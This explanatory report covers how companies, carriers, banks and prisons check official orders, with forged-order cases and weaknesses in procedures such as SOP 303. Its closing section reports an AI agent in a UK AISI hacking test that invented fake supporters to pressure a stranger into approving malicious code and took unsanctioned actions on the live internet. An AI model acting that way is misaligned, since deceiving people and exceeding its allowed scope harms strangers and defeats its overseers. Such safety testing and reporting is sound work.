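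The drawback of a shared portal is that one stolen account lets an impostor approach many companies that would otherwise each have checked him separately. Kodex can stop him at every company, but only after it has spotted him.

Criminals were still advertising access to Kodex in February 2026, according to Miller-Osborn. The advertisements may be scams, and she did not report that anyone had used the access. Still, a company that receives a request through Kodex has some reason to phone the police department to check it.

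A portal can also go offline when police need it. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* says its portal was offline for almost four hours that day, after a forged legal order led another company to freeze Kodex's web address. Companies need another way to receive emergency requests during such an outage, but falling back on ordinary email could let an impostor avoid the portal's checks.

### Public systems in Britain and the European Union

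British police forces obtain communications data through accredited single points of contact, trained specialists who handle requests on behalf of investigators. A company therefore has far fewer people to authenticate than if every detective could write to it. The specialist can also question a colleague's request before it leaves the force, which may catch one that lacks authority or has weak grounds. However, a thief who took over a specialist's account would gain more trust than an ordinary detective has.

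American companies can also receive requests directly from Britain. Microsoft says these include emergency disclosures and orders under an agreement between the British and American governments. Without such an agreement, British police would generally need a mutual legal assistance treaty. The US Department of Justice and an American court must each approve a treaty request before it reaches the company. This is slow, but it means the company can ask them about a suspicious request. A forged treaty request like the one PayPal refused would have had neither approval.

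The agreement removes that delay and those two checks. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders under the agreement for the contents of accounts. The company can still challenge an order it considers unlawful, but it has to notice the problem itself.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) sets common rules for requests that cross borders. It has applied since 18 August 2026 and imposes binding requirements and response times, according to Kodex, which sells companies a service for handling the orders. A company that doubts one of these orders has to resolve its doubts before the deadline, which is not the case for a voluntary American request.

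Kodex says it provides a secure channel that lets a government's computer system deliver a request directly to Kodex's system, without anyone handling it on arrival. In June 2026, Kodex expected the member states' own platforms to come online later that year, so part of what it describes was still planned.

A direct connection between the government's system and the company's should make lookalike addresses and copied letterheads much less useful. An impostor would have to get into the government's system, perhaps by stealing an official's login. The forged order would then reach the company through the proper channel and in the proper format. To discover the fraud, the company would probably still have to ask the issuing authority whether it had meant to send the order.

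## How do carriers and clouds check an order to cut off service?

Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) is the United States' written procedure for checking orders to cut off mobile phone service. Officials' requests to shut down a network go to carriers through a federal office, so a carrier does not have to judge an urgent message from a stranger alone. Most of the text is secret, partly because the government fears that impostors would study it. India publishes its rules for cutting off telephone and internet service in full. Cloud providers appear to have no comparable public procedure.

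### The New York tunnels

After the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, US authorities cut off mobile service in four road tunnels into Manhattan because they suspected similar attacks might follow there. They did not tell the carriers or the public beforehand. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by NSTAC, the committee that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the disorder this caused in government and industry when people most needed their phones.

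When service fails without warning, a carrier cannot immediately tell whether officials, a technical fault or an attacker caused the outage. In January 2006 the committee recommended that the government "speak with one voice" and send carriers only decisions it had already authenticated. The National Communications System, a federal telecommunications body, approved SOP 303 on 9 March 2006.

### How SOP 303 works

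A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides whether to shut down a network. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center (NCC), an office run jointly by government and industry. The NCC authenticates the request, asks the official a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. The order can cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. Once the NCC decides the shutdown is no longer needed, it starts a similar process to restore service.

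In outline, this process checks authenticity, authority and grounds, which a reviewer handling an emergency data request often has to judge alone. It also has far fewer possible senders. Thousands of police agencies can send a data request, while the NCC mainly has to recognise one adviser per state, their designees and a DHS office.

The NCC can also call back to check an order. SOP 303 has an appendix listing an emergency agency in each state, with contact details, according to *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Rotenberg, Butler and colleagues, 2014), a court filing by lawyers for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. If someone claiming to be Ohio's adviser asked for a shutdown, the NCC could ring the number listed for Ohio. Whether SOP 303 requires that call is not public. The few sentences that DHS left readable in 2013 mention fax confirmations but do not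 explain who confirms what.

The questions probably test the grounds for a shutdown better than they test the sender's identity. In *Motion for Summary Judgment* (Delery, Machen and colleagues, 2013), the government's lawyers described SOP 303 as a way of verifying that circumstances justify a shutdown, mainly to stop someone from setting off a bomb by radio signal. They also called the questions "authentication questions", so the NCC may use the answers to judge who is asking as well. But the official who requests the shutdown also answers the questions, so an adviser who had fallen for a hoax bomb threat would answer honestly and might well pass.

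Two parts of the process are harder to assess from outside. A DHS official told the court that SOP 303 lets state officials "directly engage with wireless carriers". If that means a state official can call a carrier before the NCC has finished checking, an impostor could try the same thing. The readable text also does not explain how carriers confirm that a notice really comes from the NCC. An impostor who could pose as the NCC would not need to answer its questions.

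DHS called SOP 303 a "unified voluntary process", so a carrier with doubts can presumably ask for more time. But it would be under great pressure if the message described a bomb, and its staff might, like Verizon's, never have handled a real shutdown order.

Restoring service needs as much care as cutting it off. If officials have disconnected a station because they believe a bomb there is wired to a phone, a carrier that follows a forged release instruction could reconnect the bomb while people are still nearby. NSTAC's outline also routes restoration through the NCC, so a carrier would have reason to distrust an all-clear from anyone else.

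The procedure offers no protection when officials can turn off the equipment themselves. In August 2011, officials of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco region's rail system, cut off mobile service in four stations for three hours to prevent a protest. Rotenberg and his colleagues argued that SOP 303 was in effect and would have governed the decision, but they did not show that anyone had contacted the NCC. In its summary of the later lawsuit, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says only that BART "supposedly" used the procedure.

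### Is it still in force?

The public evidence that SOP 303 is in force ends around 2016. In December 2015, Peck asked DHS for records showing the chain of command for using it (*SOP303*, Peck 2015). After several reminders, the department's cybersecurity and communications office sent him some. The reply shows which office held the records, but not whether anyone had used the procedure.

At about the same time, the trade publication Fierce Wireless reported that the NCC was part of DHS's National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center in Virginia and had the authority to cut network connections across a metropolitan area. But according to NSTAC, state advisers or DHS's operations centre make such decisions, and the NCC checks them and passes them on.

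In 2018 Congress turned the branch of DHS responsible for SOP 303 into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That agency presumably inherited the procedure, if DHS has kept it.

The age of SOP 303 matters because its checks depend on current contact details. It provides for annual reviews, but the redacted copy in the lawsuit, which DHS released in 2013, was dated 25 September 2009, according to the Clearinghouse. The reviews may have left the main text unchanged while someone updated the phone numbers separately. If nobody updated them, even a careful NCC employee making a call-back might have dialed the old number of an official who had left years earlier.

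### The fight over secrecy

EPIC asked DHS for the full text of SOP 303 in July 2012, after the BART shutdown. DHS first replied that it could find no such document. Delery and colleagues later explained that the office holding it had confused EPIC's request with someone else's. EPIC sued in February 2013, and that June DHS released a copy with almost everything blacked out. The document appeared to have seven pages of instructions and 23 pages of appendices.

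DHS cited two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold the text. One protects techniques for law enforcement investigations. The other covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "any individual".

In November 2013 the district court ruled against DHS on both exemptions. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, Boasberg (2013) held that preventing a bombing is not the same as investigating one, so the exemption for investigative techniques did not apply. To use the exemption for danger to people, DHS had to identify those at risk with some precision, and anyone who might one day be near a bomb was too broad a group.

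In a passage that Rotenberg and colleagues quote, the judge acknowledged that someone could misuse the information and declined to decide whether releasing it was in the national interest. He suggested that the government could classify SOP 303 or ask Congress to exempt it. He put his order on hold to allow time for either step or an appeal, and DHS appealed.

On appeal, DHS argued that "bad actors" could use the text to get into the process of shutting down or reactivating networks by "appropriating verification methods and then impersonating officials" who take part in the checks, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). DHS was thus worried about forged release instructions as well as forged shutdown orders.

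In February 2015 the appeals court reversed the ruling. It held that the law protects "any individual", including people nobody can name in advance, and that DHS could withhold much of SOP 303 and perhaps all of it. It sent the case back for the district court to decide whether DHS could safely release any parts. DHS released a slightly fuller version that July, and the judge required nothing more. EPIC asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the appeals court's reading would let any agency hide a record merely by saying it concerned security procedures. The Supreme Court declined in January 2016.

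The government's court victory is weak evidence that secrecy makes SOP 303 safer. The appeals court relied on a DHS official's written declaration, and courts presume that agencies make such declarations in good faith. Nobody tested whether an impostor who had read all of SOP 303 could get past the NCC.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Applied to SOP 303, this principle would mean publishing the steps while keeping any passwords and private phone numbers secret. EPIC's request would have allowed most of this, because its lawyers did not challenge DHS's decision to withhold the names, direct phone numbers and email addresses of state officials. Their aim, however, was to let the public debate when the government may cut off phones, especially during protests.

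The Kerckhoffs argument works well for a call-back, because an impostor who knows that the NCC will ring the adviser's office still has to be able to answer the adviser's phone. It works less well for a fixed list of questions, because a forger who has read them can prepare answers. DHS therefore had a reasonable case for keeping the questions secret, but the check was too weak if a stranger who learned them could defeat all of it.

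The questions may also have been hard to keep secret. DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* was unclassified, and a warning on it allowed state and local homeland security officials to share it with authorised security personnel without asking the department. Sharing an emergency plan is sensible because the people who need it must be able to read it, but it also means that copies could sit in many offices, and a thief who got into an email account at one of them might find the questions.

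### India's published rules

India shuts down networks far more routinely, and its rules for how an order should reach an operator are public. The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) give the power to suspend service to the home secretary, the top civil servant in the national home ministry or a state's home department. If unavoidable circumstances prevent the home secretary from acting, an authorised official of at least joint secretary rank can issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.

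The rules also set out how orders must be delivered. Each operator must name a "nodal officer" for every state or service area to receive suspension orders and carry them out. An officer of at least the rank of Superintendent of Police must send the order to the nodal officer, in writing or by "secure electronic communication". An order that comes from a junior constable or goes to a call centre is therefore suspect.

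The rank requirement is a test of authority, but a forger can claim any rank. A Superintendent usually runs the police in a district, so hundreds of officers could properly deliver an order. The rules do not require the nodal officer to phone the Superintendent or the home department, and they do not define a secure electronic communication. A written order can also be on paper, in which case the nodal officer has only a signature and a letterhead to examine.

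Publication gives the nodal officer something else to check. Every suspension order must be published with its reasons, the area and type of service it covers, and an end date no more than 15 days away. If the government posted each order on an official website before delivering it, an operator could compare the two, and a forger would also have to break into the website. The rules do not require the government to post orders there first or operators to compare them. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* pointed out that the draft rules did not specify how the government should publish orders, and the final rules do not either. India's Supreme Court called for publication in 2020 because it lets the people affected challenge an order. PRS added that publication also helps them prepare, for example by carrying cash when phone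 payments will not work.

Later checks would probably expose a forged order too late to prevent the damage. The government must send a copy of each order to a review committee within 24 hours, and the committee must meet within five days. But the shutdowns that PRS lists were short. In September 2024, Assam cut off mobile internet across the state for three and a half hours, and Jharkhand did so for 11 hours over two days, each to prevent cheating in a recruitment exam. A forged shutdown lasting one morning could end before anybody noticed that the committee had no copy of the order.

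PRS doubts that shutting down the internet to stop exam cheating meets the legal test of a public emergency or a threat to public safety. If PRS is right, operators have been receiving genuine orders from officials who have the power to suspend service but no lawful grounds to do so. An operator used to cutting off a whole state's internet for an exam is more likely to find a forged order plausible. But its staff also see enough real orders to know what one looks like and whom to ask about it.

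Because orders must have an end date, service can return when they expire, so there is less need for release instructions that an impostor could imitate. A review committee can also set an order aside early, but the delivery rules cover only suspension orders. They don't require a senior police officer to send the committee's decision, so the nodal officer would have to decide whether a message reporting it was real without even that check.

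### What the mobile industry asks for

GSMA's *Mandated service restriction orders (network shutdowns)*, a statement by the mobile operators' trade association, discourages shutdowns altogether. Where governments insist on them, it calls for each order to be in writing, with the legal basis, an end date and a clear audit trail to the person who authorised it.

The audit trail would be the most useful protection against forgery. It gives the operator a named person to contact, and a forger has to name someone who may deny signing the order. The association also suggests that operators use standard forms to assess orders quickly and pass them up to senior staff. A form can prompt a nervous employee at a local office to ask for the legal basis. Passing the order up also helps because a senior manager in the capital is more likely to know someone at the ministry.

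Some governments make these recommendations hard to follow. In some countries, operators risk criminal penalties or the loss of their licence if they disclose that they have received an order. They may therefore be afraid to ask a competitor whether it got the same message, although a shutdown order that reached only one of a city's networks would be a good reason for suspicion. The association also warns that local staff can face pressure from the authorities. Employees who expect trouble for questioning an order have a strong reason to comply, even if the order is forged.

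### Cloud providers and domain names

SOP 303 covers wireless networks, India's rules cover telecommunications services, and the GSMA's advice is for mobile operators. A cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres, would get little help from these if it received an urgent order to disconnect a customer. There appears to be no public list of the officials who may give such an order, and no office like the NCC to authenticate one for the provider.

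Copying SOP 303 would not be simple for cloud providers. A state adviser can order a shutdown in a tunnel because the tunnel is in the state. But a customer in Brazil may rent computers in Ireland from an American company, which would have to work out which country's officials had authority before it could check whether the order came from them. The company would also need to know exactly which account or machines the order covered, since an error could disconnect a hospital that uses the same data centre.

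An impostor may not need to claim any official power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up access to them, all accept abuse complaints from the public and can suspend customers under their own terms. The provider has less need to know who sent such a complaint, because it can often investigate the grounds itself. If someone reports that a rented server is attacking a bank, engineers can look at the traffic leaving that server. Few reviewers of emergency data requests can check a claimed kidnapping so directly.

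That advantage disappears if the sender persuades the provider to act first and investigate later, or claims that the evidence is secret. The provider would then have to verify the sender's identity. Calling the agency's published number would be a reasonable minimum. Temporarily suspending service would be easier to reverse than deleting the customer's data.

Domain name registries and registrars can also cut off a service. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com, and registrars sell those names to customers. Either can make a website unreachable at its usual address while its servers keep running. If the company receives a court order, it can ask the court whether the order is real. Kodex's portal went offline because the company that received the forged order accepted it and froze the web address.

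## Have forged orders ever shut something down or set something free?

Forged orders have both shut things down and set things free. In October 2025, one took Kodex's request portal offline. Others have hidden pages from Google's search results, got a man out of a London prison and, according to Indian police, led a bank to release money that officers had frozen. Most of the forgers who targeted accounts wanted money.

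### Freezing accounts for a ransom

According to Krebs on Security, Matt Donahue gave a hypothetical example of a forger who asks a company to freeze an account and later comes back for the money. Police in India say they have caught forgers who found a simpler way to profit from a freeze.

*Two Arrested for Impersonating Nagpur Cyber Police, Defrauding Multiple Nationalized Banks* (Nagpur Today, August 2024) reports a police allegation that two men from Mumbai emailed banks in the name of the cyber police, telling them to freeze certain customers' accounts. When the customers called to ask why, the men allegedly posed as senior officers and demanded a payment equal to the frozen amount. Once a customer had paid, police say, the men used the same fake email address to tell the bank to unfreeze the account.

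The size of the demand is puzzling, because a customer who pays as much as the bank has frozen gains nothing. The demand would make more sense if a dispute over one payment had locked a whole account, but the police did not explain this. They also did not say how many accounts the banks froze or how much the victims paid.

A customer's complaint would normally expose a false freeze within days. In this scheme, the customers complained to the forgers.

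The emails went to at least nine banks, any of which could have checked the sender's address. An assistant manager at one of them, ICICI Bank, noticed that the address did not end in "gov.in", as an official Indian address should, and went to the police.

In May 2025 a bank asked the cyber police in Navi Mumbai, a city near Mumbai, whether they had sent an email ordering it to freeze accounts. The police had not sent it, and they found that several other banks had received similar emails from the same imitation address, The Week reported in *Fraudster creates fake email ID of Navi Mumbai police* (2025). It is unclear whether any bank had frozen an account by then.

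### Releasing money the police had frozen

A forger who wants money from a frozen account can skip the first half of Donahue's example, because the police have already frozen the account. The account's owner also knows about the freeze and has a motive to end it.

A man walked into an ICICI branch in Kolkata with a letter, apparently from the city's cybercrime police, telling the bank to unfreeze 12 accounts. Police in Hyderabad, a city in another state, had frozen the accounts while investigating loan apps. The man said he was an officer from Hyderabad and threatened a bank official with "dire consequences" if the bank refused. The bank transferred 11.8 million rupees, about $150,000, to an account in Hyderabad, according to The News Minute's *Man who pretended to be a cop and defrauded ICICI bank*.

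Police later arrested the owner of the receiving account and the man they believe posed as the officer. They seized 200,000 rupees in cash from the suspected impersonator, less than 2 percent of the sum. They had arrested him before, over a similar offence in 2015, and that trial had not finished.

A bank in Kerala, in southern India, was allegedly deceived by forged orders in April 2026. It received an email from an address resembling the local cyber police's, with a forged police letter, a fake legal notice and a court order carrying a magistrate's forged signature and seal. The email told the bank to unfreeze six accounts and send 66,452 rupees, less than $1,000, to an account in another state. More emails followed, pressing the bank to hurry. The manager complained to the police on 25 June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Court Orders to Defreeze Frozen Accounts, Kerala Police Probe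 On*. The police were then still asking the bank what it had done.

In May 2025, someone broke into the mailbox of the cyber police in Junagadh, in the western state of Gujarat, and sent four banks release instructions covering about 7.4 million rupees in total. The Kolkata and Kerala forgers had only imitated the police, but these emails came from a genuine police address, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them.

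The blank subject line made ICICI suspicious enough to ask the police about the email, Gujarat Samachar reported in *Ahmedabad man busted hacking cyber police email to unfreeze bank accounts* (2025). The officers found that nobody at the station had sent it and that no officer with the name in the email worked there. They warned the banks and traced the emails to an IT specialist who had previously helped police with investigations. Police said he admitted sending them.

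ICICI was lucky as well as careful. Its question apparently went to the mailbox the intruder had broken into, so the intruder could have answered or deleted it before the officers on duty saw it.

The emails had another flaw, which the bank could find without contacting anyone. Other agencies, not the Junagadh police, had frozen the accounts. Similarly, the Kolkata letter used the name of the Kolkata police to lift a freeze that the Hyderabad police had imposed. A bank that records who ordered each freeze can refuse to lift it until that agency agrees. This check would not have stopped the Kerala forger, who wrote in the name of the police force that had asked for the freezes.

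Cryptocurrency exchanges face similar pressure. Investigators who trace stolen cryptocurrency often message an exchange on Telegram or Slack to ask it to hold the funds, because a court order can take weeks and a thief can move the funds in minutes. *False Complaints* (2025), by the tracing firm zeroShadow, describes how launderers try to get these temporary freezes lifted. Some invent an innocent source for the money. Others complain publicly and tag the exchange's chief executive, knowing that the law may forbid the exchange to explain the freeze.

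A cryptocurrency swap service received what looked like a police document about a frozen transaction. The document urged the service to review the freeze immediately and recommended releasing the funds if there was no concrete evidence against them. This was cleverer than a direct order to release them, because a service that froze funds on the strength of a chat message may have little evidence of its own. The service asked contacts who knew the police agency, and they established that the document was fake.

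zeroShadow withheld the names of the service and the agency, and it sells help with such cases, so its account is hard to check. It also did not report that any exchange had released funds because of a forged police document.

### Forged court orders sent to Google

The largest known collection of forged orders aimed at a technology company was meant to suppress bad publicity. If an American court finds that a web page is libellous, the person it defames can send the court's order to Google and ask it to remove the page from search results. Google often agrees. The order is usually addressed to the page's author, so Google is free to refuse, as it is with an emergency data request.

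The law professor Eugene Volokh found more than 90 apparently forged court orders that people had sent to Google and other companies. He describes one from 2016 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*. It appeared to be a Florida judgment that a business reporter had libelled a company called MergeworthRX, and Google hid her article in response. The company had never sued her, and the case number belonged to a different lawsuit.

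Volokh thinks Google caught most of the forgeries, because it seems to compare most orders with court records, many of which are online. This check is better than examining a signature or seal, because even a forger who can make a document look perfect cannot easily add a case to the court's files.

Michael Arnstein, a Manhattan businessman, forged a federal judge's signature on more than ten orders between 2014 and 2017 to hide bad reviews of his company. When he pleaded guilty, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said he had used them to get websites removed from Google's results. He was sentenced in 2018 to nine months in prison and fined $20,000. In *Manhattan Businessman Sentenced To Nine Months In Prison*, the office quoted the chief prosecutor as saying the forgeries "may have worked in the short term".

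Court records are little help when the order is real but the lawsuit behind it is a fraud. Volokh found about 30 cases in which the plaintiff seemed to have sued someone who did not exist. The court received a complaint and then an admission of libel from the supposed defendant, and issued the order without knowing that the defendant was made up. In roughly 30 more, a real person seems to have falsely claimed to have written the offending page and admitted that the page was untrue. Although these orders rested on false grounds, anyone who asked the court about them would have learned that they were authentic and that the judge had the power to issue them.

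Volokh also found about 60 cases in which the plaintiff had apparently made no real attempt to find the defendant. In all, he counted more than 200 forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious cases, compared with about 700 orders that seemed legitimate, though some of those may have involved frauds too subtle for him to notice. His figures come mainly from orders submitted between 2012 and October 2016 that reached a public archive of takedown demands, so they may not reflect how common such frauds are today.

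Orders in sealed cases are also hard to verify. If a company asks about one, the court may say only that the file is sealed, which neither confirms nor disproves the order. Volokh wants courts that issue sealed orders to let recipients check whether their copy matches the one on file. A cloud provider would have the same trouble verifying a secret order to shut down a service.

He also argues that companies should stay free to refuse orders from lawsuits they were not part of, because they are often the first who can spot a fraud. When he wrote, Congress was considering removing some of a platform's protection from libel claims if it ignored a court's finding. A legal duty to comply would help people with genuine judgments, since a platform can now leave a statement online even after a judge has found it libelous. But it would also pressure companies to obey fraudulent orders.

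Someone later tried to hide Volokh's own article on these frauds by claiming to own the copyright and telling Google that the law journal's version was an unauthorised copy. The claim did not require a judge's signature, so there was no need to forge one. Google did not remove the article.

Some courts now make their orders easier to check. Every genuine order from Singapore's courts carries a code that people can look up on an official website. The courts reminded the public of this in March 2026, after learning of a scam that used fake orders to demand money, according to CNA's *Singapore Courts warn of scam involving fake court orders* (2026). Recipients have to find the website independently, because a forger could print a code that leads to a fake one.

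In the United States, a Senate bill called the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act would require digital signatures on orders for surveillance, domain seizures and content removal. A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that shows who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since. As of December 2023, the bill had not advanced since July 2021, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk (2023). CoinDesk also noted that the bill would not address orders forged in the name of the tens of thousands of police agencies in other countries.

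### The prisoner who granted himself bail

In March 2014 Neil Moore was in Wandsworth prison in London, awaiting trial for fraud. Using a smuggled mobile phone, he registered a web address that closely resembled the court service's and emailed the prison, posing as a court clerk, to say that a judge had granted Moore bail. The prison released him on 10 March. TIME, citing his lawyer, reported that he gave himself up a few days later.

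There were reasons to doubt the email. It apparently misspelled Southwark Crown Court as "Southwalk", according to the Ilford Recorder. Moore had also registered his website under the Royal Courts of Justice's real address and telephone number, so anyone who rang it would have reached people who could expose him.

But a prison that ignores a genuine bail order is holding someone unlawfully, and its staff process releases as routine paperwork, so Moore's email looked routine. Unlike forgers of data requests, he did not have to claim an emergency. He later received a seven-year sentence.

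Moore's forgery worked for the same reason as the bank forgeries. The prison had walls, guards and locked doors to keep him in, but a forged message was enough to get him out once an employee believed it.

### How websites and servers have gone offline

Kodex specialises in spotting forged orders, but one took its own portal offline. Kodex had no chance to examine the order because the forger sent it to the company that controlled Kodex's web address. A forger who expects a company to be careful can send the order to one of its suppliers instead, and most online services depend on several.

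An honest mistake can have the same effect. On 16 April 2025, the video-calling company Zoom lost its main web address, zoom.us, for an hour and 47 minutes, and customers in the United States and abroad could not reach its services. GoDaddy Registry, the registry for .us addresses, and Markmonitor, Zoom's registrar, were at fault. Zoom's servers were working properly, according to Zoom (2025).

GoDaddy Registry had blocked the address because of a "communication error" with Markmonitor, its executive Bezsonoff (2025) wrote in *zoom.us Outage*. Neither company has said publicly what the message was or who misunderstood it. Murphy (2025) reported in *Zoom says GoDaddy took it down for hours* that the registry had apparently acted on Markmonitor's instructions.

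If so, checking the sender's identity would not have prevented the outage, because Markmonitor was a genuine sender entitled to give instructions about the address. The registry might have avoided the mistake by asking whether Markmonitor meant to take one of the world's best-known video services offline. In a post to a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, Jothan (2025) said the outage showed why registries and registrars ask for evidence before they disable a name. GoDaddy Registry said the companies were taking steps to prevent a repeat, but did not describe those steps.

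The attack on Tor in October 2024 relied on complaints and needed no forged or mistaken order. The Tor network hides people's identities online by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers that volunteers run in many countries. The attacker sent out traffic that seemed to come from the relays and to be probing other people's computers for weaknesses. The owners of those computers, or their automatic security systems, complained to the companies hosting the relays. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reported that the complaints led to some relays going offline.

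Each piece of data sent over the internet carries a return address, and the attacker exploited the fact that the sender can write a false one. The people who complained were real and believed that the relays had attacked them, so a hosting company that phoned them to check would have heard the same complaint again. To find out that the complaint was wrong, the company would have had to look for the suspicious traffic leaving its own network, and it would have found none.

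Tor found the source of the false traffic with help from the security groups InterSecLab and GreyNoise, and the source was shut down on 7 November, 18 days after the complaints began (gus, *Defending the Tor network*, 2024). Only a few relays went offline temporarily (Tor Project, *Arti, Rdsys, Tor network health*, 2024). Tor's users noticed nothing, but volunteers had to spend time persuading their hosting companies that they had done nothing wrong.

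### Why strangers can trigger a stop

Hosting companies have a good reason to accept complaints from strangers, even though an unverified complaint can take a computer offline. The victim of an attack usually has no connection with the company hosting the attacker. If the company accepted complaints only from people it had registered in advance, it would miss most of the attacks it could stop.

Designers of physical machines often make the same choice. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, because the person who sees a child's sleeve caught in it is probably a passer-by. Restarting it usually takes a key that only staff have. A prankster can therefore inconvenience people by stopping the escalator, but cannot restart it while a child is still trapped.

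This works because a false stop does little harm and the staff can quickly reverse it. The same logic applies to freezing cryptocurrency after a chat message. If the message was wrong, an honest customer has to wait for his money, while a delay in stopping a real theft could lose the money for good. Someone could abuse this to freeze a rival's funds, so the freeze should be short unless somebody produces better evidence.

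The logic is weaker when many people depend on the service being stopped. Disconnecting one Tor relay does little harm because traffic can take another route. When Zoom was disconnected, meetings, classes and medical appointments were interrupted all over the world, and users had no substitute for the missing web address. For the same reason, a stranger should not be able to shut off a hospital's telephones.

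The banks and the prison also had reason to be much stricter about orders to release something than about orders to stop something. But the Kolkata bank paid out because of a letter and a threat, and the prison released an inmate because of an email.

### How long the errors lasted

A forged shutdown order usually comes to light sooner than a forged release order. A website's owner and customers complain as soon as it disappears, but if a bank releases frozen money to a thief, at first only the thief knows the order was forged.

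| Case | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, April 2025 | Registry disabled the web address by mistake | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Kodex, October 2025 | Forged order led a company to freeze the web address | Almost 4 hours |
| Tor, October–November 2024 | False traffic provoked complaints that took a few relays offline | 18 days until the source was shut down |
| Wandsworth prison, March 2014 | Forged email freed a prisoner | A few days, until he gave himself up |
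| Kerala bank, 2026 | Bank allegedly unfroze accounts on forged orders | About two months before the bank complained to police |

There are too few cases here to calculate how long a typical error lasts, and the durations measure different things. Duration is also a poor measure of total harm. Zoom's outage was the shortest but affected far more people than the Kerala forgery, which involved less than $1,000.

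Hidden search results fall somewhere in between. The page is still online, so its author may not notice that people can no longer find it through Google. Arnstein kept sending forged orders for three years.

The errors also differ in how fully they could be undone. Zoom and Kodex got their addresses back, and Google can show a hidden page again. Wandsworth got its prisoner back because he chose to return. The Kolkata bank needed the police to find two men and the money.

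False releases are easier to miss, so there are probably more of them than the public cases suggest. They don't necessarily outnumber false stops, which can also go unnoticed. Banks have a reason to investigate when money goes missing, but a customer whose account is frozen for a day may blame the bank and never learn that someone forged an order.

### Telephone networks and clouds

None of these forgers posed as a government official to cut off a telephone network or a cloud provider's customer. The Kodex case comes closest, but the company that accepted the forged order controlled only a web address, which it could restore within hours.

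Profit may explain part of the difference. A forged release instruction can deliver money directly, and a forged data request produces an address that someone will pay for. Cutting off a city's phones benefits a forger only if they can demand a ransom or want the disruption itself, as a hostile government might.

A forged shutdown order would also be conspicuous in the United States, where carriers rarely receive a real one, though less so in India.

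Networks and clouds are not necessarily safe, because a successful forgery might never become public. Where the law makes shutdown orders secret, an operator that believed a forged order would think it had to keep quiet about it. Even after discovering the fraud, it could restore service and blame a technical fault, which would be less embarrassing than admitting that it had obeyed an impostor. Customers could not easily tell the difference. During Zoom's outage, they saw only that the service had stopped, and they would have seen the same thing if the instruction had been forged.

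## What could a capable AI add to this kind of forgery?

Neil Moore forged an official order without AI in 2014, using a smuggled phone in his prison cell. AI could make such forgeries more common and harder to spot. Criminals can use it to write messages and copy voices. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser, might deceive people without anyone telling it to. If a company uses AI to review requests, the AI might accept a forgery that a person would have questioned.

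### Cloned voices and telephone checks

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the people they contacted were current or former senior officials. The impostors built rapport with their targets and then tried to get into their personal accounts. They could use a hijacked account to reach other officials or to ask for information or money (Vicens, 2025, *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*).

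In December the FBI said the impersonations went back to 2023 and that impostors had posed as White House officials, Cabinet members and members of Congress, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). The impostors used an encrypted messaging app to discuss policy, propose meetings with high-ranking officials, and ask for personal documents or a wire transfer. None of these requests was an order to a company to disclose data or cut off a service. In a later notice, the FBI described criminals who posed as its staff and used AI-generated videos and imitation websites to cheat people who had already been defrauded.

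These warnings are good evidence that criminals clone officials' voices, but much weaker evidence of how well this works, because the FBI did not say how many people the impostors had fooled.

When a company checks an emergency order by telephone, a cloned voice helps an impostor only if the impostor calls first or supplies the number. If the reviewer dials the number on the police department's website, the impostor cannot answer. Even when the impostor is on the line, a cloned voice adds little if the reviewer has never spoken to the officer. The Amazon employee who phoned to confirm a forged request had no way of knowing what the real officer sounded like, so any confident adult could have played the officer without a cloned voice.

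Voice cloning is more dangerous when the listener knows the person being imitated. An employee at the NCC, the office that checks shutdown orders for US carriers, might recognise the voice of a state's homeland security adviser and skip the call-back. The FBI's advice to get to know the local field office carries the same risk if a reviewer starts to trust a familiar voice on an incoming call.

A personal question can expose a cloned voice. In 2024, a Ferrari executive caught one by asking the caller about a book the real person had recommended, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. This works for colleagues, but a reviewer in California and a sheriff's deputy in Florida usually have no shared past to ask about.

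### An agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent created fake people to pressure a stranger into approving malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the episode.

AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

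The conditions were much looser than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to avoid tricking people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

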